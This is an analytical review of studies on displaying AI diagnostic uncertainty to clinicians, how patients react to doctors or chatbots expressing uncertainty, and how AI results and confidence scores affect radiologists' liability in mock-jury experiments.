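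In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment on a certainty index for computer readings of heart tracings. The 91 participants were looking for STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. According to Jackson and colleagues, showing certainty improved diagnostic performance, but performance fell when the index showed high certainty. They suggest automation bias as a possible reason, which would make sense if some of the highly certain readings were wrong, since a high score makes an error more persuasive.

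### Confident mistakes and misplaced warnings

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tested an uncertainty score on a model that identifies types of blood cell. Five medical experts judged nine images, each shown with the model's prediction and uncertainty score. The model had classified three images correctly with low uncertainty, three wrongly with high uncertainty, and three wrongly with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

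The researchers conclude that scores alone aren't enough to prevent overreliance. But in 15 of those 30 responses, the model's error came with a reassuring score, so an expert who followed the scores perfectly would still have agreed with the model. Nobody judged the images without a score, so the experiment can't show whether the scores reduced overreliance, increased it or had no effect.

The survey also made the score look less useful than it normally would be. On thousands of test images, the score distinguished wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 93%, and only 0.3% of the most confident predictions were wrong. In the survey, half of the low-uncertainty predictions were wrong. Including so many errors was a reasonable way to study confident mistakes with few questions, but the 40% agreement rate doesn't apply to ordinary use as a result.

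A weak score can also turn people against correct advice. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed this with 210 UK adults and a puzzle. Participants read an AI's messages about which piece it had placed and decided whether to accept the move. Most of them couldn't see the board. The researchers varied the message:

| AI's message | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
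|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| With the description, and doubt expressed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| With the description, and doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Expressions of doubt worked well when the researchers, who knew the answers, added them to about half of the wrong moves. A real tool would have to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, which in this experiment barely separated wrong moves from right ones. When doubt was added based on that estimate, people rejected many more correct moves and were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than when they saw only the description.

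Clinicians know far more about their patients than these participants knew about the puzzle, so the figures won't apply to clinical practice, though the mechanism might. If a language model's confidence hardly differs between right and wrong answers, doctors could come to discount its good advice along with the bad.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Even an informative warning may not improve diagnosis. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, outside medicine, in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as intended. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

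Something similar seems to have happened in the larynx biopsy study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, where the tool's confidence was low whenever both it and the pathologist missed a cancer. The pathologists had also missed most of these cancers without the tool, so relying on their own judgement wouldn't have helped much. A low score could still have been useful if it had led them to ask a colleague or order another test.

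A tool can also point out that the evidence for a diagnosis is incomplete. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained a language model called ConfiDx to compare patients' notes with written diagnostic criteria. In one case, the notes suggested acute liver failure but didn't meet the criterion of no earlier cirrhosis, so the patient might instead have had cirrhosis that had suddenly worsened. This uncertainty about the evidence is separate from the model's confidence in its answer.

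Clinicians first diagnosed 200 cases, then considered ConfiDx's response to their diagnoses. With its help, they were 10.7% better at recognising uncertain cases and 26.3% better at explaining the uncertainty, but their diagnostic accuracy didn't improve substantially. Part of the gain may have come from reviewing the cases a second time, and part from scoring based on criteria similar to those the model had learned. Still, recognising that a diagnosis is unproven is useful if it leads to the test needed to confirm it.

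The figures for one group of experts also show how hard it is to turn a warning into a correction. Their initial diagnosis was right in 162 cases and wrong in 38:

| Expert's initial diagnosis | ConfiDx agreed | ConfiDx disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 148 | 14 |
| Wrong | 10 | 28 |

The expert was wrong in 28 of the 42 cases (67%) where ConfiDx disagreed, but in only 10 of the 158 (6%) where it agreed. Disagreement was therefore a strong reason to reconsider, and reviewing those 42 cases would have covered nearly three-quarters of the errors. The experts still corrected few of their errors overall. ConfiDx's alternative may often have been wrong too, since it was less accurate than the experts when working alone. The notes may also have lacked the information needed to find the right answer.

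How a clinician should respond to a low confidence score from the AI depends partly on the clinician's own confidence. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2020 skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues with 456 participants, in which those who were less sure of their own diagnosis were more likely to switch to the AI's. Tschandl and colleagues advise experts who are confident in their initial diagnosis to ignore the AI. This advice is sensible only if the experts' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. When the expert and the AI both have low confidence, more information would help more than choosing between their diagnoses.

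### Explaining why the tool is uncertain

An explanation of uncertainty could tell the clinician what information to look for. Wang and colleagues build theirs into the calculation of the score. The model compresses an image or patient record into a short list of features and bases its prediction on them. A second network then tries to reconstruct the original from the same features. A poor reconstruction suggests that the case is unlike those in the training data. The score gives more weight to the parts that influenced the prediction most:

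uncertainty = sum over all parts of (reconstruction error × importance to the prediction)

The explanation shows how much each part of the input contributes to the total uncertainty, as a heatmap for an image or a list for a patient record. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank. The total uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "Smoker: Yes". An oncologist who saw this said a yes-or-no answer was not enough and the model needed data on how much the man smoked.

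In the blood cell survey, the five experts gave a first answer, then saw a heatmap and said whether it changed their confidence in the prediction. The heatmaps tended to raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In 4 of the 15 responses to these, the expert became more confident in the prediction because the heatmap highlighted the same features that the expert had found doubtful.

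The survey is too small to show how often this would happen, and the experts reported changes in confidence, not new diagnoses. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, explanations of AI advice improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and made it worse in 2.

The benefit of explanations may depend on expertise. In the second study of AI certainty in that review, by Prinster and colleagues, 220 participants read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the AI's certainty was low, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. One possible reason is that an expert can check whether the highlighted area is abnormal, while a non-expert may have to trust the explanation.

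### Whether clinicians notice the display

Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Uncertainty*, compared two ways of displaying the same uncertainty. Their model predicts whether a patient will develop cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease over two years, and the result is shown as coloured bands. The simpler version marks high uncertainty with a black strip, while the other also makes the colours duller as uncertainty rises. Ten experts in neurology, brain imaging and dementia research, not all of them clinicians, judged six patients in both versions without being told that the patients were the same.

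The experts trusted highly uncertain predictions more when they saw the graded colours, but were more confident in their own decisions with the simple strip. They changed their judgement between versions in 23 of 66 comparisons (35%), so the format may affect decisions, although some experts would probably change their minds even if they saw the same version twice. Ten experts and six patients should give 60 comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

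The researchers treat the higher trust as a benefit of the graded display. But they don't report whether the experts' judgements were accurate, and more trust in a model's least certain predictions isn't obviously good. The experts' ratings after each set of images are also hard to interpret. For trustworthiness, the graded display averaged 8.2 and the strip 1.8. All four pairs of averages add up to exactly 10, with the same spread for both displays, so the experts may have been dividing points between the two rather than rating each separately. Every display included some uncertainty information, so the study can't show what would happen without it.

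Screen recordings give more direct evidence of attention. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which shows a patient's risk over time, the factors behind it and a written recommendation. The 16 participants worked or trained in kidney medicine and obstetrics, and included nurses and medical students. In recordings of 12 of them, senior clinicians examined points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved more often between past trends and current results. Only three of the 12 were juniors, but the difference suggests that some users may hardly look at the details that could reveal a mistake.

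Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five without it, and about half used AICare first. Their confidence in their assessments rose significantly with the system. Accuracy was analysed for only eight of them, at one hospital:

| Participants | Right without AICare | Right with AICare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seniors | 14 of 25 (56%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| 3 juniors | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
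| All 8 | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The study shows that people felt surer but not that they were right more often, though it was too small to rule out a real improvement. It also compared using the whole system with using no AI, so it can't isolate the effect of displaying a risk.

Detailed displays of uncertainty can discourage people from checking an AI's answers, even when the displays are meant to prompt checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made participants agree with the model more often. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere. No format reliably improved accuracy. These participants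 had to find answers they didn't know, and clinicians might use the same cues differently.

### Which studies met the conditions

The table applies the three conditions to the experiments with enough detail to judge:

| Study | Was the uncertainty signal informative? | Could clinicians do better on uncertain cases? | Did they notice and use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, but difficult images may explain the reaction |
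| Wang and colleagues | Yes in testing, less so in the survey | Unclear | Unclear without a comparison group |
| Reyes and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Probably |
| Zhou and colleagues | Partly | Better at recognising uncertainty, with little change in diagnosis | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weakly on the cases used | Unclear | Seniors more than juniors |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | Yes for shared errors | Mostly not | Unclear |

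The entry for AICare reflects an AUROC of 64% on the ten cases that the eight participants assessed, compared with 90% when the researchers tested the model on far more patients. With only ten cases, the lower figure could easily be due to chance. But the model could help the participants only to the extent that its predicted risks matched the patients they assessed.

No study in the table clearly met all three conditions, so the disappointing results don't rule out effective confidence displays. But they give little reason to expect that adding a percentage to an existing tool will make clinicians rely on it more appropriately. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI probabilities in the uncertain middle range even made the radiologists' assessments worse.

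The best evidence in favour is the heart-tracing experiment by Knoery and colleagues, in which performance improved overall but fell when the computer's certainty was high. A hospital would have the most reason to try such a display where its own records show that low confidence scores identify errors, and where clinicians can respond usefully, such as by repeating a heart tracing or asking a cardiologist. It would also need to check what happens when the tool is wrong and its score is high.

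## How patients respond to stated uncertainty

A doctor who sees a low confidence score still has to decide what to tell the patient. Many doctors worry that admitting uncertainty will frighten patients or reduce their trust in the doctor. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking people to imagine a consultation, and their studies often fail to distinguish between whether patients trust the doctor or tool, whether they understand how uncertain the diagnosis is, and what they do next.

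A patient who is told that a normal scan has ruled out a bleed after a sudden headache may trust the doctor completely and stay at home when the headache gets worse. If the doctor says instead that scans occasionally miss a bleed, the patient may leave with slightly less trust but come back in time. Measuring only trust would therefore make the false reassurance look like the better approach.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

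Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, randomly assigned 71 parents in a large US city to read one of three versions of a consultation about a sick child. Medical Xpress' *Patients react better when doctors imply uncertainty, rather than state it directly* (2018) gives examples of the wording:

- "I'm not sure which disease this is"
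- "it could be this disease or this other disease"
- "it is most likely this disease"

Parents who read the open admission of uncertainty thought the doctor less competent, had less trust and confidence in the doctor, and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. Parents rated the doctor similarly whether the doctor listed possible diagnoses or gave a single "most likely" diagnosis.

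With about 24 parents per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences (roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more). The list and the "most likely" version may therefore differ more than they appeared to. The open admission in these examples also names no disease, so parents may have reacted to getting less information rather than to the admission. The questionnaire measured parents' intentions and their opinion of the doctor, but not whether they understood that the diagnosis might be wrong. Parents may have trusted the "most likely" version more partly because it sounded more certain.

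Some people respond well when a doctor expresses uncertainty. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients*, participants watched videos of a doctor who expressed more or less uncertainty. Some thought words such as "likely" made the doctor seem more honest, while fewer thought they showed a lack of confidence. Some also expected that hearing more uncertainty would make patients more likely to return if they got worse, although others felt able to return after hearing less.

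### What doctors tell patients

What patients hear depends heavily on which doctor they see. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) gave 36 UK hospital doctors the same four written cases, none with a certain diagnosis, and asked what they would tell a typical patient.

| Case | What the doctor told the patient | Share of doctors |
|---|---|---|
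| Long-standing bowel symptoms | Only the most likely diagnosis | 47% |
| Anaemia | A possible harmless cause | 83% |
| Anaemia | Cancer as a possible cause | 42% |
| Chest pain | That the cause was unclear | 36% |
| Headache | Something about how well the scan detects a bleed | 39% |
| Headache | That the cause was unclear | 25% |

In the anaemia case, more than half of the doctors would have sent the patient for a test for myeloma, a blood cancer, without mentioning cancer. In the headache case, 77% told the patient to return if symptoms got worse or didn't go away, without saying that they might have missed something serious, and only one doctor gave that reason.

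The doctors often wanted the same things but disagreed about how to achieve them. Most thought naming an unlikely cancer would cause needless worry. Others thought patients would already be worried about cancer or would look up their symptoms, and would feel calmer if they knew the doctor had considered it. Some expected candour to build trust, and others expected it to make them look incompetent. One doctor favoured naming cancer because a patient who knows what a test is for will phone if the results never arrive.

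These doctors were speaking to an interviewer and might say more, or less, to a real patient. But Cox and colleagues cite a US study in which 28% of trainee doctors didn't discuss diagnostic uncertainty at all with people acting as patients. According to *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, one study of patients with late cancer diagnoses found that their family doctors had often attributed their symptoms to a harmless cause without mentioning alternatives. That study can't show how often such explanations are wrong, because it excluded patients whose symptoms did have a harmless cause.

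Doctors have little evidence to guide how they communicate uncertainty to patients. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a systematic review, screened 1,237 studies and included 19. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty* found eleven publications that advised clinicians to acknowledge uncertainty openly, but only three studies whose data supported the advice.

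### Warnings on an online tool

Software can state its limits without any awkwardness, but users may take no notice. Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024), in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, asked people to imagine that they had early kidney cancer and had to choose between monitoring it and having part of the kidney removed. Participants made a choice, looked at a tool that estimated the benefit of surgery, and chose again. The tool carried one of three messages:

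- no statement about uncertainty
- a statement that the true benefit might be higher or lower, because other factors affect outcomes
- a statement that the estimates were "less well tested" for people with the participant's characteristics

Among 1,777 UK participants, the statements had no measurable effect on how trustworthy the tool seemed or on whether people changed their treatment choice. In an international sample of 2,068, the "less well tested" statement lowered average trust in the tool only slightly, from 5.08 to 4.95.

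These results are good evidence that telling people about a tool's limits does not make them trust it less, but they are less encouraging about whether people understand those limits. People have a reason to rely less on a tool that is less well tested on people like them, but these participants hardly did so, even though the warning began with the word "ATTENTION" in bold. They saw the tool once and answered questions afterwards, so some may have missed or forgotten the warning. Recchia and colleagues suggest that developers may have to call the evidence "low" quality before people discount it.

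In the UK experiment, people's existing trust in medical and scientific institutions mattered much more than the uncertainty statements or the logos on the tool. The statements and logos together explained less than 1% of the variation in how trustworthy people found the tool, and adding this general trust raised the figure to about 9%. Among people who first chose monitoring, those with more of this trust were also more likely to switch to surgery after seeing the tool. However, Landrum (2026) concludes that people who are sceptical of traditional medical authority may judge AI health advice more favourably.

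The experiments concerned treatment, and patients might respond differently to uncertainty about a diagnosis. People who found the scenario unrealistic also trusted the tool less, which is a reason for caution about every study that asks people to imagine being ill.

### Chatbots that hedge

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about five health problems, such as chest pain and a child's fever. Ten replies were accurate and five were not. Some had a confident tone and others a tentative one. Averaging the published ratings for each kind of reply, on a seven-point scale, gives:

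| Chatbot's reply | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident tone (5 replies) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative tone (5 replies) | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident tone (3 replies) | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative tone (2 replies) | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Tentative phrasing made almost no difference to how confident the chatbot sounded to participants. They seem to have heard sensible advice as more confident than questionable advice, whatever the tone. A developer who adds "probably" to a reply therefore can't assume that users will notice the doubt.

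The last two rows are weak evidence that hedging makes wrong advice more persuasive, because the advice differed in content as well as tone. One tentative reply blamed a headache with disturbed vision on "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% of participants thought it accurate. A confident reply said that heartburn is never dangerous and should be ignored. Only 11% believed it, but many people would doubt that advice in any tone.

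The study can't separate the effects of accuracy, tone and the presence of a disclaimer because it didn't fully cross them, so many combinations never appeared for a given health problem. The researchers also didn't randomise anything, and every participant saw the same replies in the same order. An AI tool wrote the replies, nobody checked that the two tones sounded different, and the researchers judged accuracy themselves without a clinician.

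The results for disclaimers were mixed. Between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after replies with a disclaimer, compared with between 41% and about 88% after replies without one. But six of the seven replies with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with half of the eight without one. People have more reason to seek a second opinion after inaccurate advice, so this comparison could make disclaimers look less useful than they are. The 41% figure, for an inaccurate reply about a feverish child, is also doubtful because the published limits for "neutral" and "disagree" answers would leave more than a fifth of the responses to that reply unaccounted for.

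A disclaimer may be of little use if the user has prompted the chatbot poorly. If they leave out an important symptom, for example, the chatbot's stated confidence applies to a different case from theirs. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes research in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab but did worse than a Google search when volunteers used them, because of how the volunteers prompted them.

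### When the AI and the doctor disagree

Disagreement between an AI and a doctor reveals uncertainty even if neither expresses any. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, randomly assigned 1,606 US adults to imagine one of four results from a lung cancer screening scan. A "low" result meant a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% chance of cancer and a repeat scan in six months. A "medium" result meant a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% chance and an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed scan. The radiologist recommended the plan that matched their own reading.

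| Radiologist's reading | AI's reading | Chose immediate PET-CT | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No AI | 37% | 4.57 |
| Low | Low | 37% | 4.55 |
| Low | Medium | 52% | 4.01 |
| Medium | Low | 64% | 4.63 |

When the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, 48% of participants chose the radiologist's plan, compared with 63–64% in the other groups. They also rated this radiologist lower as a provider (6.8 out of 10, versus about 7.5). Madanay and colleagues describe this as a penalty and warn that it could lead radiologists to recommend unnecessary tests.

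A warning from the AI alone raised the share choosing a PET-CT by 15 percentage points, while a warning from the radiologist alone raised it by about 27, so the choices don't show that people trusted the AI more than the radiologist. Wanting the test after conflicting readings can be reasonable. A patient who gave equal weight to the middle of each range, 1.5% and 10%, would estimate the risk at just under 6%, which is in the range for immediate imaging. Whether equal weight is right depends on how accurate the AI and the radiologist are, which participants had no information about.

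There is weaker support for the finding that people did not think less of radiologists who recommended more testing than the AI. No group saw a radiologist find a medium risk alone or with the AI's agreement, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's lower reading weakened confidence in the radiologist. The average also combines opposite reactions. People who generally want everything possible done agreed more strongly with the cautious radiologist, and people who prefer to do only what is necessary agreed less.

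Patients' medical history can also affect how they respond. In the survey *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, participants with a previous abnormal mammogram were much more willing than others to have further tests when only the AI found a problem. Their odds of agreeing were about 11 times as high, but the estimate is very imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 46.

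In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 135 US adults discuss stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who then offered to consult an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed with Dr. Alex, participants saw more medical uncertainty and therefore trusted the doctor less. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor lazier. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* attributes the impression of laziness to disagreement, but the journal abstract and the earlier conference abstract, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients' Trust*, both attribute it to agreement. The session ended with a recommendation for a type of talking therapy, so the experiment provides little evidence about how patients would respond to a disputed cancer diagnosis.

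### The manner of telling

Patients seem to care how a doctor uses AI as well as what the AI concludes. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four eye consultations. They trusted the doctor's decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features in the images (5.00 compared with 5.37 on a seven-point scale). Their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly (5.42 compared with 5.62).

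A second experiment with 570 people produced the same pattern, but the loss of trust disappeared when the doctor examined the images before looking at the AI's suggestion. A doctor who has done this can usefully tell the patient, "I looked at your scan first, and then checked it against the software." The pattern also shows that trust isn't a reliable measure of behaviour. A hospital that measured only trust might abandon a tool even though patients were about as willing to follow the advice.

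Admitting uncertainty may therefore reduce patients' trust, but mainly when a doctor says only "I'm not sure". Parents responded better to a doctor who named the possibilities, and written warnings hardly affected trust in the kidney cancer tool. A doctor can admit doubt and also explain what the tests have ruled out, which causes are most likely and when to come back. None of these studies compared that fuller explanation with a bare admission of doubt, so its advantage is plausible but unproven.

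In an experiment described in the scoping review of advice to clinicians, cancer patients better understood how much survival times vary when the doctor discussed that variation explicitly. Three publications in the same review advised adapting the message to the patient, for example by using softer phrases such as "it could be".

Chen suggests telling patients that one of the doctor's tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. Wording this soft might preserve trust, but a patient could miss that the AI's output conflicted with the doctor's judgement. The experiment didn't test that wording, and whether patients are entitled to a plainer statement is partly a question of consent.

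### A conversation about AI before surgery

The largest reported benefit of talking to patients about AI comes from a trial in which AI wasn't used in their care. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, randomised 120 people awaiting planned surgery at a Turkish hospital. Half had a five-to-seven-minute conversation with a nurse, who explained that AI may support staff but doesn't replace them, that staff remain responsible for decisions, and that information from AI can be general or uncertain. The other half had a similarly long conversation about routine preparation for surgery.

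| Outcome | AI conversation | Routine conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the conversation (4–20) | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Anxiety shortly before surgery | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| Anxiety fell by at least 2 points | 48 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Anxiety fell by at least 1 point | 60 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Perceived control shortly before surgery (8–40) | 25.8 | 22.6 |

After adjustment for starting anxiety, the difference was 2.56 points (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 2.87). Without adjustment, it was 1.15 standard deviations, well above the small to moderate effects that psychological preparation for surgery usually has. The groups differed even more in their uncertainty about AI, by 2.5 standard deviations. But those questions closely matched what the nurses had told only one group, so this gap mostly shows that patients had taken in the message.

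Patients reported all the outcomes themselves, and both they and the nurses knew which conversation had taken place. Someone who has just had a reassuring talk may feel they ought to report less anxiety. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen calculate that a bias of 0.56 points would bring the effect below the 2 points they consider meaningful, and they call a bias of that size entirely plausible. They think the direction of the effect is probably real but its size is inflated.

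The results are also unusually uniform. With 60 patients per group, such a narrow confidence interval implies a correlation of about 0.95 between patients' anxiety scores before and after the conversation. For perceived control, the implied correlation is about 0.96, even though the items on that questionnaire didn't agree well with one another. Their internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.51 at the start and 0.60 at the end. If those figures measured the questionnaire's reliability, the two sets of scores shouldn't correlate by more than about

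√(0.51 × 0.60) = 0.55

Cronbach's alpha can understate reliability, and patients who answered the same questions several times before surgery may have given the same answers each time. But repetition doesn't easily explain why all 60 patients in one group became less anxious while hardly anyone in the other did. Another team should check the individual answers and repeat the trial before a hospital relies on an effect this large.

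Even if the effect is real, explaining uncertainty may not have caused it. The conversation also included a promise that qualified staff remained in charge, which could calm a nervous patient by itself. The trial measured how uncertain patients felt, not whether their beliefs about AI were correct. As the researchers acknowledge, a patient who wrongly concluded that AI was authoritative would also have reported less uncertainty.

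### Numeracy, literacy and language

The people most likely to misunderstand a statement of uncertainty are often missing from these studies. The surgical trial excluded patients with communication difficulties that prevented informed participation, and the lung screening experiment recruited only English speakers. In the chatbot survey, just 6 of the 115 participants said they weren't confident about understanding health information.

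That survey found no significant link between self-rated health literacy and trust in the chatbot. Literacy could still matter, because people who understand health information well should trust accurate advice more and inaccurate advice less, and the two effects could cancel out in an overall average. To detect this, the researchers would have had to test whether literacy widened the gap between trust in accurate advice and trust in inaccurate advice. People can also misjudge their own literacy, so a short test would be more informative. Recchia and colleagues did test numeracy, but most of their participants were comfortable with online tools.

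In the surgical trial, the estimated reduction in anxiety was 2.97 points for patients who rated their ability to use online health information as low and 2.18 for those who rated it as high. A plain explanation may help most when patients find health information hard to use, but this was an exploratory result from a trial whose main effect is in doubt.

Some patients may also respond more to the words in a report than to the numbers. In the lung screening experiment, the report paired "probably benign" with 1–2% and "suspicious" with 5–15%. A patient who finds percentages difficult might react mainly to "suspicious", and the experiment can't show which part of the report people used. A hedge such as "probably" may also be stronger in one language than in another, and the chatbot survey combined answers to its English and German versions.

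Doctors' assumptions about what patients can follow also affect what doctors tell them. Some doctors Cox and colleagues interviewed did not mention myeloma because they thought most patients wouldn't have heard of it, and one believed that older patients prefer to "hear it straight". If doctors say less to people they expect to struggle, those patients may get the least explanation of when to come back. A doctor could check a patient's understanding by asking them to describe, in their own words, what they would do if the symptoms returned.

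## Liability in mock-jury experiments and in law

When a missed diagnosis leads to a lawsuit, the AI's output can become evidence about the doctor who followed or overrode it. In mock-jury experiments, people blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed if the AI found it, and less if they know how often the AI is wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested how jurors respond to a confidence score for an individual patient, and courts have barely begun to deal with such evidence.

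### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Bernstein and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and was being sued. One group of 652 read about a brain bleed, and another of 682 about lung cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) gives the one question everyone answered: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

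The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, with or without a stated error rate. An AI that had found the abnormality came with a false discovery rate of 50% (half of its positive results are wrong), and one that had missed it came with a false omission rate of 1% (1 in 100 of its negative results is wrong). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

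| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, a correct AI result raised the share siding with the patient by 17 percentage points compared with no AI. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist gave no significant protection. Disclosing the false discovery rate removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In the cancer case, disclosing either error rate also helped the radiologist, but only by 6 or 7 points. With about 136 people per version, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

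According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% rate better than the 1% rate, which makes the AI sound very reliable. Participants may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable tool must have been hard to see. Testing a false omission rate of 20% would help distinguish the two explanations. If any reminder that AI is imperfect makes people more forgiving, a 20% rate should help the radiologist at least as much as a 1% rate.

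In a real trial, the patient's lawyer could also use the 50% figure. If half of the AI's flags are right, a flagged stroke patient has an even chance of a bleed before anyone considers the radiologist's reading, which is a strong reason to look again. The participants didn't hear a lawyer make that argument, heard no expert witnesses, and didn't discuss the case with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict how often real patients would win.

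An earlier experiment also found that agreeing with AI can protect a doctor. In it, 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose (Medical Xpress, 2021). Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended standard care, even though the patient was harmed.

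### Reading the scan twice

The same team's second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects blame. The 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms whose doctor needed to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that can worsen bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

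In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

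The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the first experiment when the radiologist used no AI. The comparison is only approximate, because the second experiment had no group without AI. The second experiment also had no condition in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result, so it can't show whether people valued the independent first reading or just the extra effort.

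AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation seems unlikely here, because the radiologist had contradicted it. A second reading may have made the disagreement seem more considered. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says practices will have to weigh the lower legal risk against the extra reading time.

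### A confidence score for one patient

Both of the error rates in the first experiment were averages over many patients. A confidence score would give the jury a number for the patient in the case, and it could help or hurt the doctor depending on the score and what the doctor did:

| Recorded score | Doctor overrode a correct result | Doctor followed a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| High | Suggests that the doctor dismissed a strong warning | Helps to show that relying on the tool was reasonable |
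| Low | Helps to show that the override was reasonable | Suggests that the doctor should have checked further |

Suppose a tool raises 1,000 flags, half scored at 90% and half at 10%, and both scores are well calibrated. The first 500 flags include 450 bleeds and the other 500 include 50, so the overall false discovery rate is 50%, as in the experiment. If radiologists dismiss 4% of the bleeds scored at 90% and 60% of those scored at 10%, they miss 18 in the first group and 30 in the second. Without scores, the radiologists in all 48 cases could cite the 50% false discovery rate in their defence. Scores on record would strengthen the defence in the 30 cases scored at 10% and weaken it in the 18 scored at 90%.

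A low score wouldn't fully excuse a clinician for overriding the AI's flag, because even a 10% chance of a bleed may be far too high to give t-PA without another opinion. A high score wouldn't prove negligence either, because the score may be wrong, like the "90%" printed beside every flag in the earlier example. A lawyer who presents a score should therefore have to show how well such scores have matched diagnoses at the hospital involved.

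The jury should also know whether the doctor saw the probability the tool calculated, since some tools display only a label. A probability found later in the software's records might be evidence that the developer withheld useful information, but if the doctor never saw it, it is little evidence of how careful the doctor was.

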